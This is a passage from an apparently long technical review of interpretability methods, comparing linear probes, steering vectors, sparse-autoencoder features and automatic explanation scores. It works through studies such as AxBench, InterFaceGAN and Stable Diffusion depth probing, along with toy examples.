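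This control is stricter than steering with one random direction because the random features go through the same selection as the trained ones. The best match among 65,536 random directions in MusicGen's 2,048-dimensional space would have a cosine of roughly 0.1 with any given target, about five times the typical value. If features from random dictionaries achieved nearly the same gain as those from trained ones, success would be little evidence for the label. The researcher should also report target effect and preservation separately, because averaging them would give half the maximum score to an edit that changes nothing.

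One could test whether a model ignores a direction by adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering direction that already works and measuring how much the edited picture changes. If the model ignores the perpendicular vector, steering with it alone should also leave the picture almost unchanged. This test would catch the problem in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment, where the added vectors scored as high as the steering vector.

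Two experiments on image networks come close to the frozen-SAE control, though neither used a model that generates images. Li used frozen decoders to test whether a random feature can reproduce a particular trained feature's effect, not whether it can edit a picture equally well. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activated their features, without making any edits. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

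For music, the listening study by Singh and colleagues would be a good place to start. An SAE trained on MusicGen with a frozen random decoder could supply its own best 50 features, and listeners could compare clips steered with those features to clips steered with the study's. Where a method adds up hundreds of features, as Staniszewski and colleagues' did for mood, the frozen-decoder SAE should be allowed as many, with the same tuning.

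## Probing compared with editing

Two directions that produce the same edit may track different things in unedited runs. Researchers usually use a probe to test which one tracks the concept. They collect activations, label each activation *h* for the concept, and train weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h* + *b* is high when the concept is present. They then test the probe on activations held out from training.

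A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the model but not that the model uses it, as with the sentiment probe in Joshi and colleagues' example. The probe's label can also be wrong, because a probe for "old face" may be accurate by detecting glasses.

A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the model when the probe is powerful. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) uses a small four-block transformer to recover depth and camera position from the activations of video models. A probe like that can do part of the calculation itself. Linear probes reduce this problem but don't remove it, so careful researchers also probe a network with random weights, or train a classifier on simpler inputs such as word counts, for comparison.

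### Why the best reader need not be the best editor

Suppose a face generator has an activation of two numbers. Let *a* be 1 for an old face and −1 for a young one, and *g* be 1 for a face with glasses and −1 for one without. The network stores them as

*h* = (*a* + *g*, *g*)

and its later layers draw age from *h*₁ − *h*₂ and glasses from *h*₂. Half the faces are old, and half of each age group wear glasses. (The example is invented.)

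| Direction | Accuracy as a probe for age | Change in age when added | Change in glasses when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 100% | +2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 75% | +1 | 0 |

The probe (1, −1) detects age perfectly because subtracting *h*₂ cancels the effect of glasses on *h*₁. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers *h*₂, so the edit ages the face and starts to remove its glasses. Adding (1, 0) changes only age, but (1, 0) is a poor probe because *h*₁ is 0 both for an old face without glasses and for a young face with them.

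Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the activation pattern that varies with the probe's score, as Haufe and colleagues described for brain recordings in 2014. In the example, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is also the direction of the difference between the average old and average young activations. This is one reason steering with an average difference often works better than steering with a probe.

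The average difference mixes in other attributes when they are correlated with age. If 80% of old faces and 20% of young ones wear glasses, the average difference becomes (3.2, 1.2), and adding it raises age by 2 and glasses by 1.2. The probe (1, −1) still measures age perfectly, but adding either direction no longer changes age alone.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two kinds:

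*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the average difference, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the example with uncorrelated glasses, the direction is (1 + λ, −1), which moves from the perfect probe towards the clean edit as λ grows.

The experiments covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three language models. Stronger edits do more damage, so the directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the average difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the average difference in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 when the layer also varied.

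How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the average difference did. For sentiment, the best probe did about as well as the average difference (99 to 111%).

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an even larger separation in Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes detected fairly well which values a text emphasised, but their directions were almost unrelated to those of the vectors that changed this emphasis. The average cosine between them was 0.025 to 0.037 depending on the layer, no higher than expected for random directions. A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because the vectors *v* and *w* in the previous section's toy model produced the same edit despite being at right angles.

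### Depth in a diffusion model

Probing and editing agreed in an early study of Stable Diffusion v1, which newer generators have since replaced. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether the model represents the layout of a scene while it is still removing noise. They generated 1,000 pictures and kept 617. A segmentation model, TRACER, outlined the main object in each finished picture, and another network, MiDaS, estimated the depth at each point. They trained linear probes to predict the outline and the depths from the activations at each of the 15 denoising steps.

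For the outlines, the score was the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × area of overlap ÷ (area of one outline + area of the other)

| Activations | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained model, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Random weights, step 15 (best result) | 0.30 | 0.95 |

At step 5 the picture still looks very noisy to a person. The probe had found the layout of a hotel room by then, but MiDaS could not estimate the room's depth from the partly denoised picture until step 11. So at step 5 the activations contained information about the layout that was hard to get from the picture.

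For the edit, Chen and colleagues shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. Keeping the same prompt and starting noise, they adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe predicted the shifted outline. They then used TRACER to outline the main object in the new picture. This outline matched the requested one with a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited picture. A similar edit to the depth map reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.63.

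This is good evidence of control, because the five positions requested for each picture were random, and general damage to the activations would be unlikely to put the object in the right place each time. A random edit of the same size would have tested that directly. But Chen and colleagues did not score how well the rest of the picture was preserved, and they used TRACER for both the labels and the final score, as Paek and colleagues did with the pitch tracker in their study of audio codecs.

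The timing also gives some support to the claim that the model uses the layout information. The layout was readable within the first few steps, and edits at later steps could not effectively move the object. We would expect this if the model used the information to settle the layout early, though it might also use a parallel route.

### Entangled attributes in InterFaceGAN

InterFaceGAN, a method from the GAN period, used the probe's direction itself as the edit. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated 500,000 faces and scored them with an attribute classifier. For each of five attributes, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using only the 512 random numbers that the generator starts from. If *n* is the unit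 vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, the edit to the starting numbers *z* is

*z′* = *z* + α*n*

The classifiers were 96 to 100% accurate on clear cases that they had not seen in training, and 75 to 90% on all faces. Moving along *n* changed the pose, smile, age, gender or glasses as intended, though the evidence for this is mostly example pictures. These edits, like Daujotas's edits to CLIP embeddings, change the generator's input rather than its internal activations.

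Reading and editing agreed here because the starting numbers are independent and have unit variance. Their covariance matrix is therefore the identity matrix, so the conversion described above leaves the probe unchanged. The internal activations of a network rarely have such a covariance matrix.

The attributes were still entangled, so making a face older also tended to make it more male. The table compares the cosine between two edit directions with the correlation between the same attributes in the generated faces.

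| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. Their remedy was to subtract the unwanted component:

*n*(age only) = *n*(age) − 0.49 × *n*(gender)

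Faces edited with the new direction aged without becoming more male. Likewise, in the two-number example, removing the component of (1, −1) along the glasses probe (0, 1) leaves the clean edit, (1, 0).

Subtracting the overlap between two directions failed in a second space. StyleGAN, a later generator, first converts its starting numbers into another list of numbers, which need not be independent or equally spread. In the space of these converted numbers, the age direction also added glasses, even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction and there was almost no overlap to subtract. Two directions can therefore have a cosine near zero and still change the same thing in the picture.

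### Newer image and video models

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) studies the direction from which a picture shows a pair of objects. A probe could work this out from the objects' sizes and shadows if the test cameras were in the same range as the training cameras. The researchers therefore tested the probes on cameras outside that range, which is a stricter test of detection than ordinary accuracy. Probes on seven of eight vision models still worked there, while decoders that used only the visible geometry failed.

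In PixArt-α, an image transformer, one block writes the viewing direction into a two-dimensional part of the activation, which carries it to later layers. Clamping this part did not rotate the generated view, and neither did guiding generation with the probe's gradient. The paper attributes this to the model reading the viewing direction at the positions of the objects. The failed edits are therefore evidence that this part of the activation can't be used to control the view, but the model may still use the information it carries.

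Researchers have probed video models more than they have edited them. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trains linear probes to detect whether a video is physically plausible. It then adds random noise to the activations of one block at a time and scores the regenerated video with the trained probe. This can show which blocks affect the probe's score, but it doesn't test whether moving activations along the probe's direction would make a video more plausible. The score also comes from the probe rather than an independent judge.

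*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) uses probes on the model's current estimate of the finished output as a baseline for probes on its activations. If a property can be predicted equally well from both, the probe's success on the activations is not evidence of a separate internal representation. Chen and colleagues ran TRACER and MiDaS on partly denoised images for a similar purpose.

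### Information that steering does not reach

Results on language models suggest why an accurate probe may not lead to a successful edit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared three measurements at each layer. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation and checks whether the right next word already ranks first. A nonlinear probe does the same after a small trained network corrects the activation. Steering adds the average difference in activations between two groups of prompts and measures the change in a target word's probability.

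For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the nonlinear probe was 91% accurate by layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the logit lens stayed at zero until layer 18. Steering had an effect at layer 24 but not at layer 13. For geography, the nonlinear probe reached 100% and the logit lens 28%. Even a linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. At the first layers, a linear probe can probably rely on which words are in the prompt.

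Billa built 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, to test which concepts could be steered. In five models, a concept's best logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a continent raised the target word's probability by 0.77, while steering on concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01.

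Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored zero on both measures. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.52 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. The study measured only the next word and steered only with average differences, so a concept that did not respond might still respond to another method. Verdini and colleagues' results on speaking rate follow a similar pattern.

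Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, introduced the term *predict/control discrepancy* for cases in which the best vector for predicting behaviour differs from the best one for changing it. They suggest that copying between positions could cause it. Suppose a language model represents toxic content along a direction *v*, and an attention layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one:

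*t′*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *A t*ᵢ₋₁

Toxicity in the previous word then appears along *Av*. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt will find *Av* if that word is a harmless one like "the". But the model's next word may depend mainly on *v*. The best edit would be some mixture *c*₁*v* + *c*₂*Av*, and researchers would need experiments to find the right amounts. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative. Attention also copies information between the patches of an image, so a similar mechanism might explain why PixArt-α's viewing direction could be read in one place but not changed there.

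Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested the discrepancy between probing and editing on ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and snow. Their probes were 100% accurate on both training and test sentences in all four language models, but steering with them took larger changes to the activations than editing through the logit lens. They suggest that the probes had learned accidental regularities in their 200 pairs of sentences, and perfect accuracy cannot rule this out. However, the comparison favours the logit lens, because the logit lens works directly with words and an edit counted as successful if the topic word appeared.

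A probe may be able to read a property that editing can't increase. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether an answer will be correct. It reports seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. The edits affected the output, but none consistently raised the success rate on new questions. The tests were small, but a probe could easily detect from an activation that a question is hard even if the activation contains no direction that makes the question easier.

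### Features that look separate until someone steers them

An edit can also change several concepts besides the intended one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of two small language models. Most features predicted only one concept, though each concept was usually spread over about ten features. They therefore expected that steering a feature would leave unrelated concepts unchanged.

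They steered with the feature most correlated with each concept, setting it to five times its highest value. A probe on the model's last layer measured the changes in every concept:

selectivity = change in the target concept ÷ sum of the changes in unrelated concepts

A score below 1 means the unwanted changes add up to more than the intended one. The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data. The best individual features scored up to 1.29.

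Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interact. But each feature still changed several concepts, so independence between features does not show that either one affects only the concept it is labeled with.

Five times the maximum is a strong intervention, and a weaker one might have been more selective. The measurements also come from a probe inside the model, so they don't establish how different the resulting text would look. Despite these limits, the study is a useful warning about preservation tests in images. A "smile" feature that is active only on smiling faces may still change the apparent age when it is added.

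### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared reading and editing on a larger scale by scoring both for the same 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and half ordinary replies without it from the model under test. The detection test added harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

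For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), for how well it followed the instruction (*i*), and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any rating is 0, the score is defined as 0. A fluent reply that follows the instruction but ignores the concept therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. The benchmark uses half of the instructions to select the best strength and the other half to score the method. This split avoids the upward bias in D-Scope's gains.

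These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature with the best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main axis of variation (PCA) | 0.652 | 0.105 |

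The first three methods were statistically tied on detection, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. The probe steered slightly worse than the PCA direction, which was a poor detector. The average difference and the probe used the same examples and steering formula, so their different steering scores must come mainly from the directions themselves.

The two SAE rows show that choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering. Wu and colleagues conclude that better classification does not directly lead to better steering, and they attribute the low SAE scores partly to poor automatic labels. Other researchers later got better steering from SAEs by selecting features differently.

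The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text reached 0.914 without using the model's activations. The positive and ordinary examples in the training data also came from different language models, so a probe could have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. The harder negative examples would expose some of this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. A direction for another model's style would be a poor way to insert a concept, which may be one reason the probe steered so badly.

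### What agreement between the tests adds

A probe's accuracy is evidence that a direction in the model's activations can be used to detect a property of the output, and a successful edit is evidence that the direction can be used to control that property. If researchers choose the direction using only unedited runs, the edit also tests a prediction about how changing the activations along that direction will affect the output.

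Passing both tests doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The instructor's pedal in the driving-school car would pass both, and so would the direction *v* in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

Agreement between probing and editing is also weaker evidence when both tests can make the same mistake. If nearly every old face in the data has glasses, a probe for age may detect glasses instead, and an edit based on that probe may add them. An age classifier trained on similar photographs may rate the edited face as older. To catch this mistake, both tests need to include old faces without glasses and young faces with them.

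When an accurate probe fails to steer the model, the cause could be the direction, layer or position of the edit, so a researcher should vary all three before concluding that the model doesn't use the information. The covariance conversion is a good first test because it takes little compute. If the converted direction works and the probe's own weights do not, the probe detected the concept but its weights were a poor direction for editing it. If no direction works at any layer or position, the information is more likely to be a by-product that the model doesn't use.

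## Automatic explanation scores compared with editing

An autointerpretability score measures how well a written description of a feature predicts when that feature is active. The method starts with an unlabelled feature, whereas probing starts with a concept and looks for a direction that tracks it. A language model writes and tests the descriptions, so researchers can score thousands of features and compare whole dictionaries. They often take a high score as a sign that a feature will also be good for steering.

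### How the score is made

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, set out the recipe of a common benchmark for language models, SAEBench. For each feature it has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the feature's activity at every token.
2. Collect passages of 21 tokens: 12 around the feature's strongest activations, 7 around weaker ones and 10 from random places.
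3. Show a language model 15 of the active passages, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what sets the feature off.
4. Show it the description and 14 new passages without marks: two with the strongest activity, two with weaker activity and ten random ones, in mixed order. Ask which of them activate the feature.
5. Compare the answers with the recorded activity. The score is the share of the 14 passages that the language model gets right.

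Suppose the description is "mentions of coffee" and the feature is active in four of the 14 passages. If the language model picks three of those four and no others, it is right about 13 of the 14 passages, and the score is 93%.

The scale is easy to misread because ten of the 14 test passages are random. If the feature is inactive in all ten, a language model that answers "none" every time scores 71%. One that recognises the two strongest passages but misses the two weaker ones scores 86%. A description can therefore score well even if it fits only the feature's strongest activity, as "Golden Gate Bridge" did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

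Other versions change the question in step 4. In *simulation* scoring, the language model predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In *fuzzing*, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones where the feature is active.

All these versions test only the detection claim. The encoder alone determines when an SAE feature is active, but steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. Replacing that direction with a random vector after training would leave the feature's explanation score unchanged, but steering with it would have a quite different effect.

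### High scores in networks that have learned nothing

A feature can get a high score even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They used fuzzing to score 100 features from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

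Both did much better than a control in which every token received new random numbers each time it appeared. This suggests that the random networks beat the control because they still turn the same word into a similar activation each time. An SAE can then find a direction for that word, which "the word *river*" accurately describes. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks were mostly active on one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens.

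The scores measure detection correctly, but they don't separate what the model has learned from what was already in the text. There is a related problem with the dictionary, since Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random parts had explanation scores nearly as high as those of ordinary SAEs.

An editing test would do better than an automatic explanation score on a language model with random weights. Such a model produces nonsense whatever anyone adds to its activations, so no feature in it could make it write about rivers. The advantage is smaller if only part of the network is random. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed GPT-2's answers even after they had replaced one layer's weights with random matrices.

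### Whether better-explained dictionaries steer better

Wang and colleagues compared explanation scores with steering scores for 90 SAEs. They trained 30 for each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), combining five designs with six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's explanation score was an average over 100 random features. The steering score came from the AxBench procedure, in which a language model rates the steered replies for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

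They compared the two rankings of SAEs with *Kendall's coefficient*:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) ÷ all pairs

Four SAEs with invented scores show how it works.

| SAE | Explanation score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.15 |

There are six pairs. A has a better explanation score than C and also steers better, so both rankings place A above C. The rankings also match on A and D, B and C, and B and D, but differ on A and B and on C and D. The coefficient is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. It would be 1 if the rankings were identical, −1 if one reversed the other, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

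For the real SAEs it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the better explanation score also steers better in about 65% of pairs, where a coin toss would give 50%. The link was stronger in sparser SAEs:

| Features active per token (approximate) | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
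| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row compares only 15 SAEs, and two unrelated rankings of 15 items would often give correlations up to about 0.37 in either direction. Only the first row's correlation is clearly different from chance. The six rows average 0.17, lower than the overall 0.298, so part of the overall correlation may come from sparsity affecting both scores.

Explanation scores and steering scores would be somewhat related even if explanation scores measured nothing about control. The concepts in the steering test come from the SAE's own features, so a bad description can lower both scores. For example, if a feature makes the model write about boats but its description is "trains", the description predicts the feature's activity poorly, and the judge finds no trains in the steered text.

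Noise may hide part of the relationship between explanation scores and steering. The average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, depending on the language model, which means many of the ranked SAEs hardly steered the model. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't establish whether the better-explained features within one SAE steer better than the others, which is what someone choosing a feature would want to know.

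Wang and colleagues then selected features that had a large effect on the model. To measure this effect, they amplified each feature tenfold after the neutral phrase "From my experience," and recorded how much the probability of the most likely next token changed. Steering with the selected features raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, because they tried several subset sizes and kept the best one for each SAE.

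They report that the correlation with explanation scores then disappeared and conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best. The coefficient was −0.07, but it compares explanation scores with each SAE's percentage improvement, not its new steering score. Suppose one SAE goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and a better-explained one from 0.20 to 0.40. The first improves by 200% and the second by 100%, yet the second still steers better. The near-zero coefficient therefore shows that explanation scores don't predict which SAEs gain most from selection, but they may still predict how well the selected features steer.

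### Features for reading and features for writing

The link may be weak partly because many features mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two roles separately. It applies the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction to list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most.

The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature strongly after "In my experience," and look at whichever listed token the model now ranks highest:

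output score = *P*(with the feature amplified) − *P*(without)

*P* is the token's probability, reduced slightly if many other tokens rank above it. A score near 1 means amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the listed words.

Two features of Gemma 2 show the contrast. The first, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and favours the same word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it, the text did not contain "primary" at moderate strengths, and at high strength it repeated "school" at length. The second feature, in layer 22, favours the word "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. At a well-chosen strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

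Arad and colleagues count the first case as a failure of steering, which it is for anyone who wants text about primary things. But the case seems to support the feature's label. The model continued as if it had just read "primary", and "school" is a natural next word. A feature that means "the previous word is *primary*" should have this effect. The editing test fails only because it checks whether the labelled word appears in the output, rather than whether the output is what a model would write after reading that word.

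The "hair" feature has the opposite problem. A description based on its most activating tokens could easily miss what the feature makes the model write, because those tokens are not "hair" or any other word on the feature's list.

In a random sample of 100 features from each layer, input scores were high in roughly the first half of the network, and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, although researchers often look there for abstract concepts, so the two scores probably miss some kinds of useful features.

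This division fits language models well because their input and output are both words. It fits diffusion models less well because each denoising step takes in a noisy picture and produces a cleaner one, so a feature for fur could both register fur from the previous step and help draw it in the next. Xu and colleagues use only activity to search for a "red dress" feature, so they could still find one that mainly registers redness.

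### How much selection improves steering

Arad and colleagues then went back to AxBench, where SAE features had steered poorly, and kept only features with a high enough output score. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in their own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
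| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 20, the score is nearly three times the original figure (0.546 ÷ 0.191), but only 1.9 times the score from the paper's own unfiltered run. At layer 31, the ratios are 3.4 and 1.2. The main claim of a two- to threefold improvement therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The unfiltered run is the fairer baseline because it differs from the filtered result only in the selection.

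Arad and colleagues suggest that their baseline is higher than the original benchmark's because they drew different instructions or because language-model judges are unstable. The way they averaged the ratings may also have contributed. Suppose one reply gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. The harmonic mean of each reply's ratings is 0, so the average score is 0. Arad and colleagues instead averaged each rating over the replies first, which gives 1, 1 and 2 here and a combined score of 1.2. Wang and colleagues, who follow the AxBench procedure, describe scoring each reply before averaging. If the original benchmark did the same, part of the difference between the baselines comes from the order of averaging.

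The filtered score also covers fewer concepts, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature and dropping a feature removes its concept from the average. Researchers can use the filter to see which features to avoid, but they may be left without a feature for a concept they need.

### Whether selecting by effect is circular

For practical steering, it is harmless to choose features because they change the output and then test whether they do, as long as the final test uses new prompts. This apparent circularity may still weaken the evidence for a feature's label, depending on the criterion used to select the features.

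The clearest problem is in another of Arad and colleagues' experiments, which is hardly a test of a label because it used the same tokens to choose the features and to score them. They selected features that raised the probability of the tokens on the feature's logit-lens list, then counted how often tokens from that list appeared in the steered text. Selection raised the count from about 0.5 or 0.6 listed tokens per text to between 1.1 and 1.4, while dropping the same number of features at random made no difference. This shows that an effect after one short phrase carries over to other openings, since 49 of the 50 in the test were different.

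Their AxBench result is more independent. In AxBench, the concept is a written description, typically based on the texts that activate the feature, and a language model judges whether the concept appears in the reply. The selection still favours agreement somewhat, because the description and the list of favoured tokens are often about the same thing.

Wang and colleagues select features that change the next-token probability a lot, whatever the token is. A feature labelled "trains" that makes the model write about boats could easily pass this selection and would still fail a test of its label. In terms of the likelihood ratio, selecting for any strong effect removes features that are too weak to test and shouldn't make wrong labels much more likely to pass. Selecting for the labelled effect makes wrong labels more likely to pass as well as right ones, because it also keeps features that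 produced that effect by luck or as one of several effects.

Either kind of selection changes what the pass rate describes. If a researcher keeps 40% of the features and 80% of those pass, the 80% applies only to the kept features, and the pass rate for the whole dictionary could be as low as 32%. Reporting both numbers would solve this.

### Effects that the description doesn't predict

A description can predict a feature's activity perfectly and still leave out much of what steering the feature does. In Anthropic's study of social bias and politics, for example, steering the anti-abortion feature also changed answers about immigration. Anthropic calls such changes *off-target effects* and notes that this feature does not seem to be active in texts about immigration. An explanation score could not have revealed this effect, because the correct prediction for those texts is that the feature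 is inactive.

However, the feature may not be the cause of these side effects. In a small comparison by Anthropic, changing the prompt instead of the feature had similarly broad effects on answers about abortion and immigration. People's views on the two issues often go together, and a model that has learned this will tend to change both answers with either method. A prompt that asks for the same change is therefore a useful control. If steering changes much more than the prompt does, the feature or the steering strength is the more likely cause.

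Summary scores can also obscure side effects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered language models away from stereotyped answers. Steering suppressed these answers as intended in models with only basic training, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. The aggregate measures did not reveal this.

A feature's automatic description may also be wrong about both when the feature is active and what changing it does. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, using feature descriptions written by the language model o4-mini. One feature in layer 29 was described as "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they turned the feature down strongly and gave Llama a sentence about people at a funeral lowering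 something, Llama avoided "coffin" and wrote words such as "casket".

Here the feature's activity and steering effects are consistent, and only the label is wrong. An editing test that used prompts about drinks would presumably have supported "coffee". The explanation score might not have revealed the mistake either, because ten random passages of 21 tokens will almost never contain the word "coffin". To tell "coffee" from "coff", someone has to think of the alternative description and look for inputs on which the two predict different results. A similar feature labelled "Morocco" was active on words such as "morsel" and "morals".

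Some of the other features were wrong in different ways:

| Description | What happened |
|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on exposure in photography, and steering it down removed the word there too |
| Mentions of tennis | A small push changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, a larger one to tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Active on "Racing Pigeon", but steering changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin |
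| Discussions of climate change | Active on 97% of all tokens |

The pigeon feature is the hardest to reconcile with the assumption that activity and effect are interchangeable, since the robin appeared at three different strengths. Explanation scores are useful for catching descriptions like the climate feature's, which presumably came from its strongest examples. A test on random passages should have shown straight away that it was inaccurate.

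Features with identical descriptions could behave differently. Three features in different layers were all described as "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects when steered. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features, and it was hard to tell from their descriptions which one would respond most to a given coffee-related term.

Ronge and colleagues also found features that worked as expected. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. They chose all their examples by hand and lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the study shows that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

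### How many visual features steer at all

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one feature at a time to a very high value at every position of an image and measured how this changed the probabilities that CLIP assigned to thousands of candidate words.

Their measure adds up the squares of the changes. If steering moves all the probability onto *n* words in equal shares, the result is about

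*n* × (1 ÷ *n*)² = 1 ÷ *n*

A feature counted as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to concentrating the probability on fewer than ten words. In layer 11, 11% of features passed (1,322 of 12,000). About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability onto a single word, such as "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features passed.

Individual neurons were steerable about as often as SAE features. The SAE's advantage was its size. In samples of a quarter of each, the features could promote about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50.

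The 11% figure doesn't measure how many labels are accurate, because the metric never compares the promoted words with a description. A feature that split the probability between "carrot" and "organization" would count as steerable. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of the other 89% may represent something real that has no word in the list, or may work only together with other features. CLIP doesn't generate images, so the figure may not apply to an image generator, where D-Scope found usable features for a wide range of concepts.

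People who work with interpretability features seem to find steering more convincing than descriptions. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers two debugging tasks on CLIP. In one, a word written across the picture misled the model. In the other, the model's guess about someone's job depended on their gender. Participants first saw only which features mattered and what those features appeared to represent, and could then turn features up or down. Six of the eight based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on whether an explanation sounded plausible.

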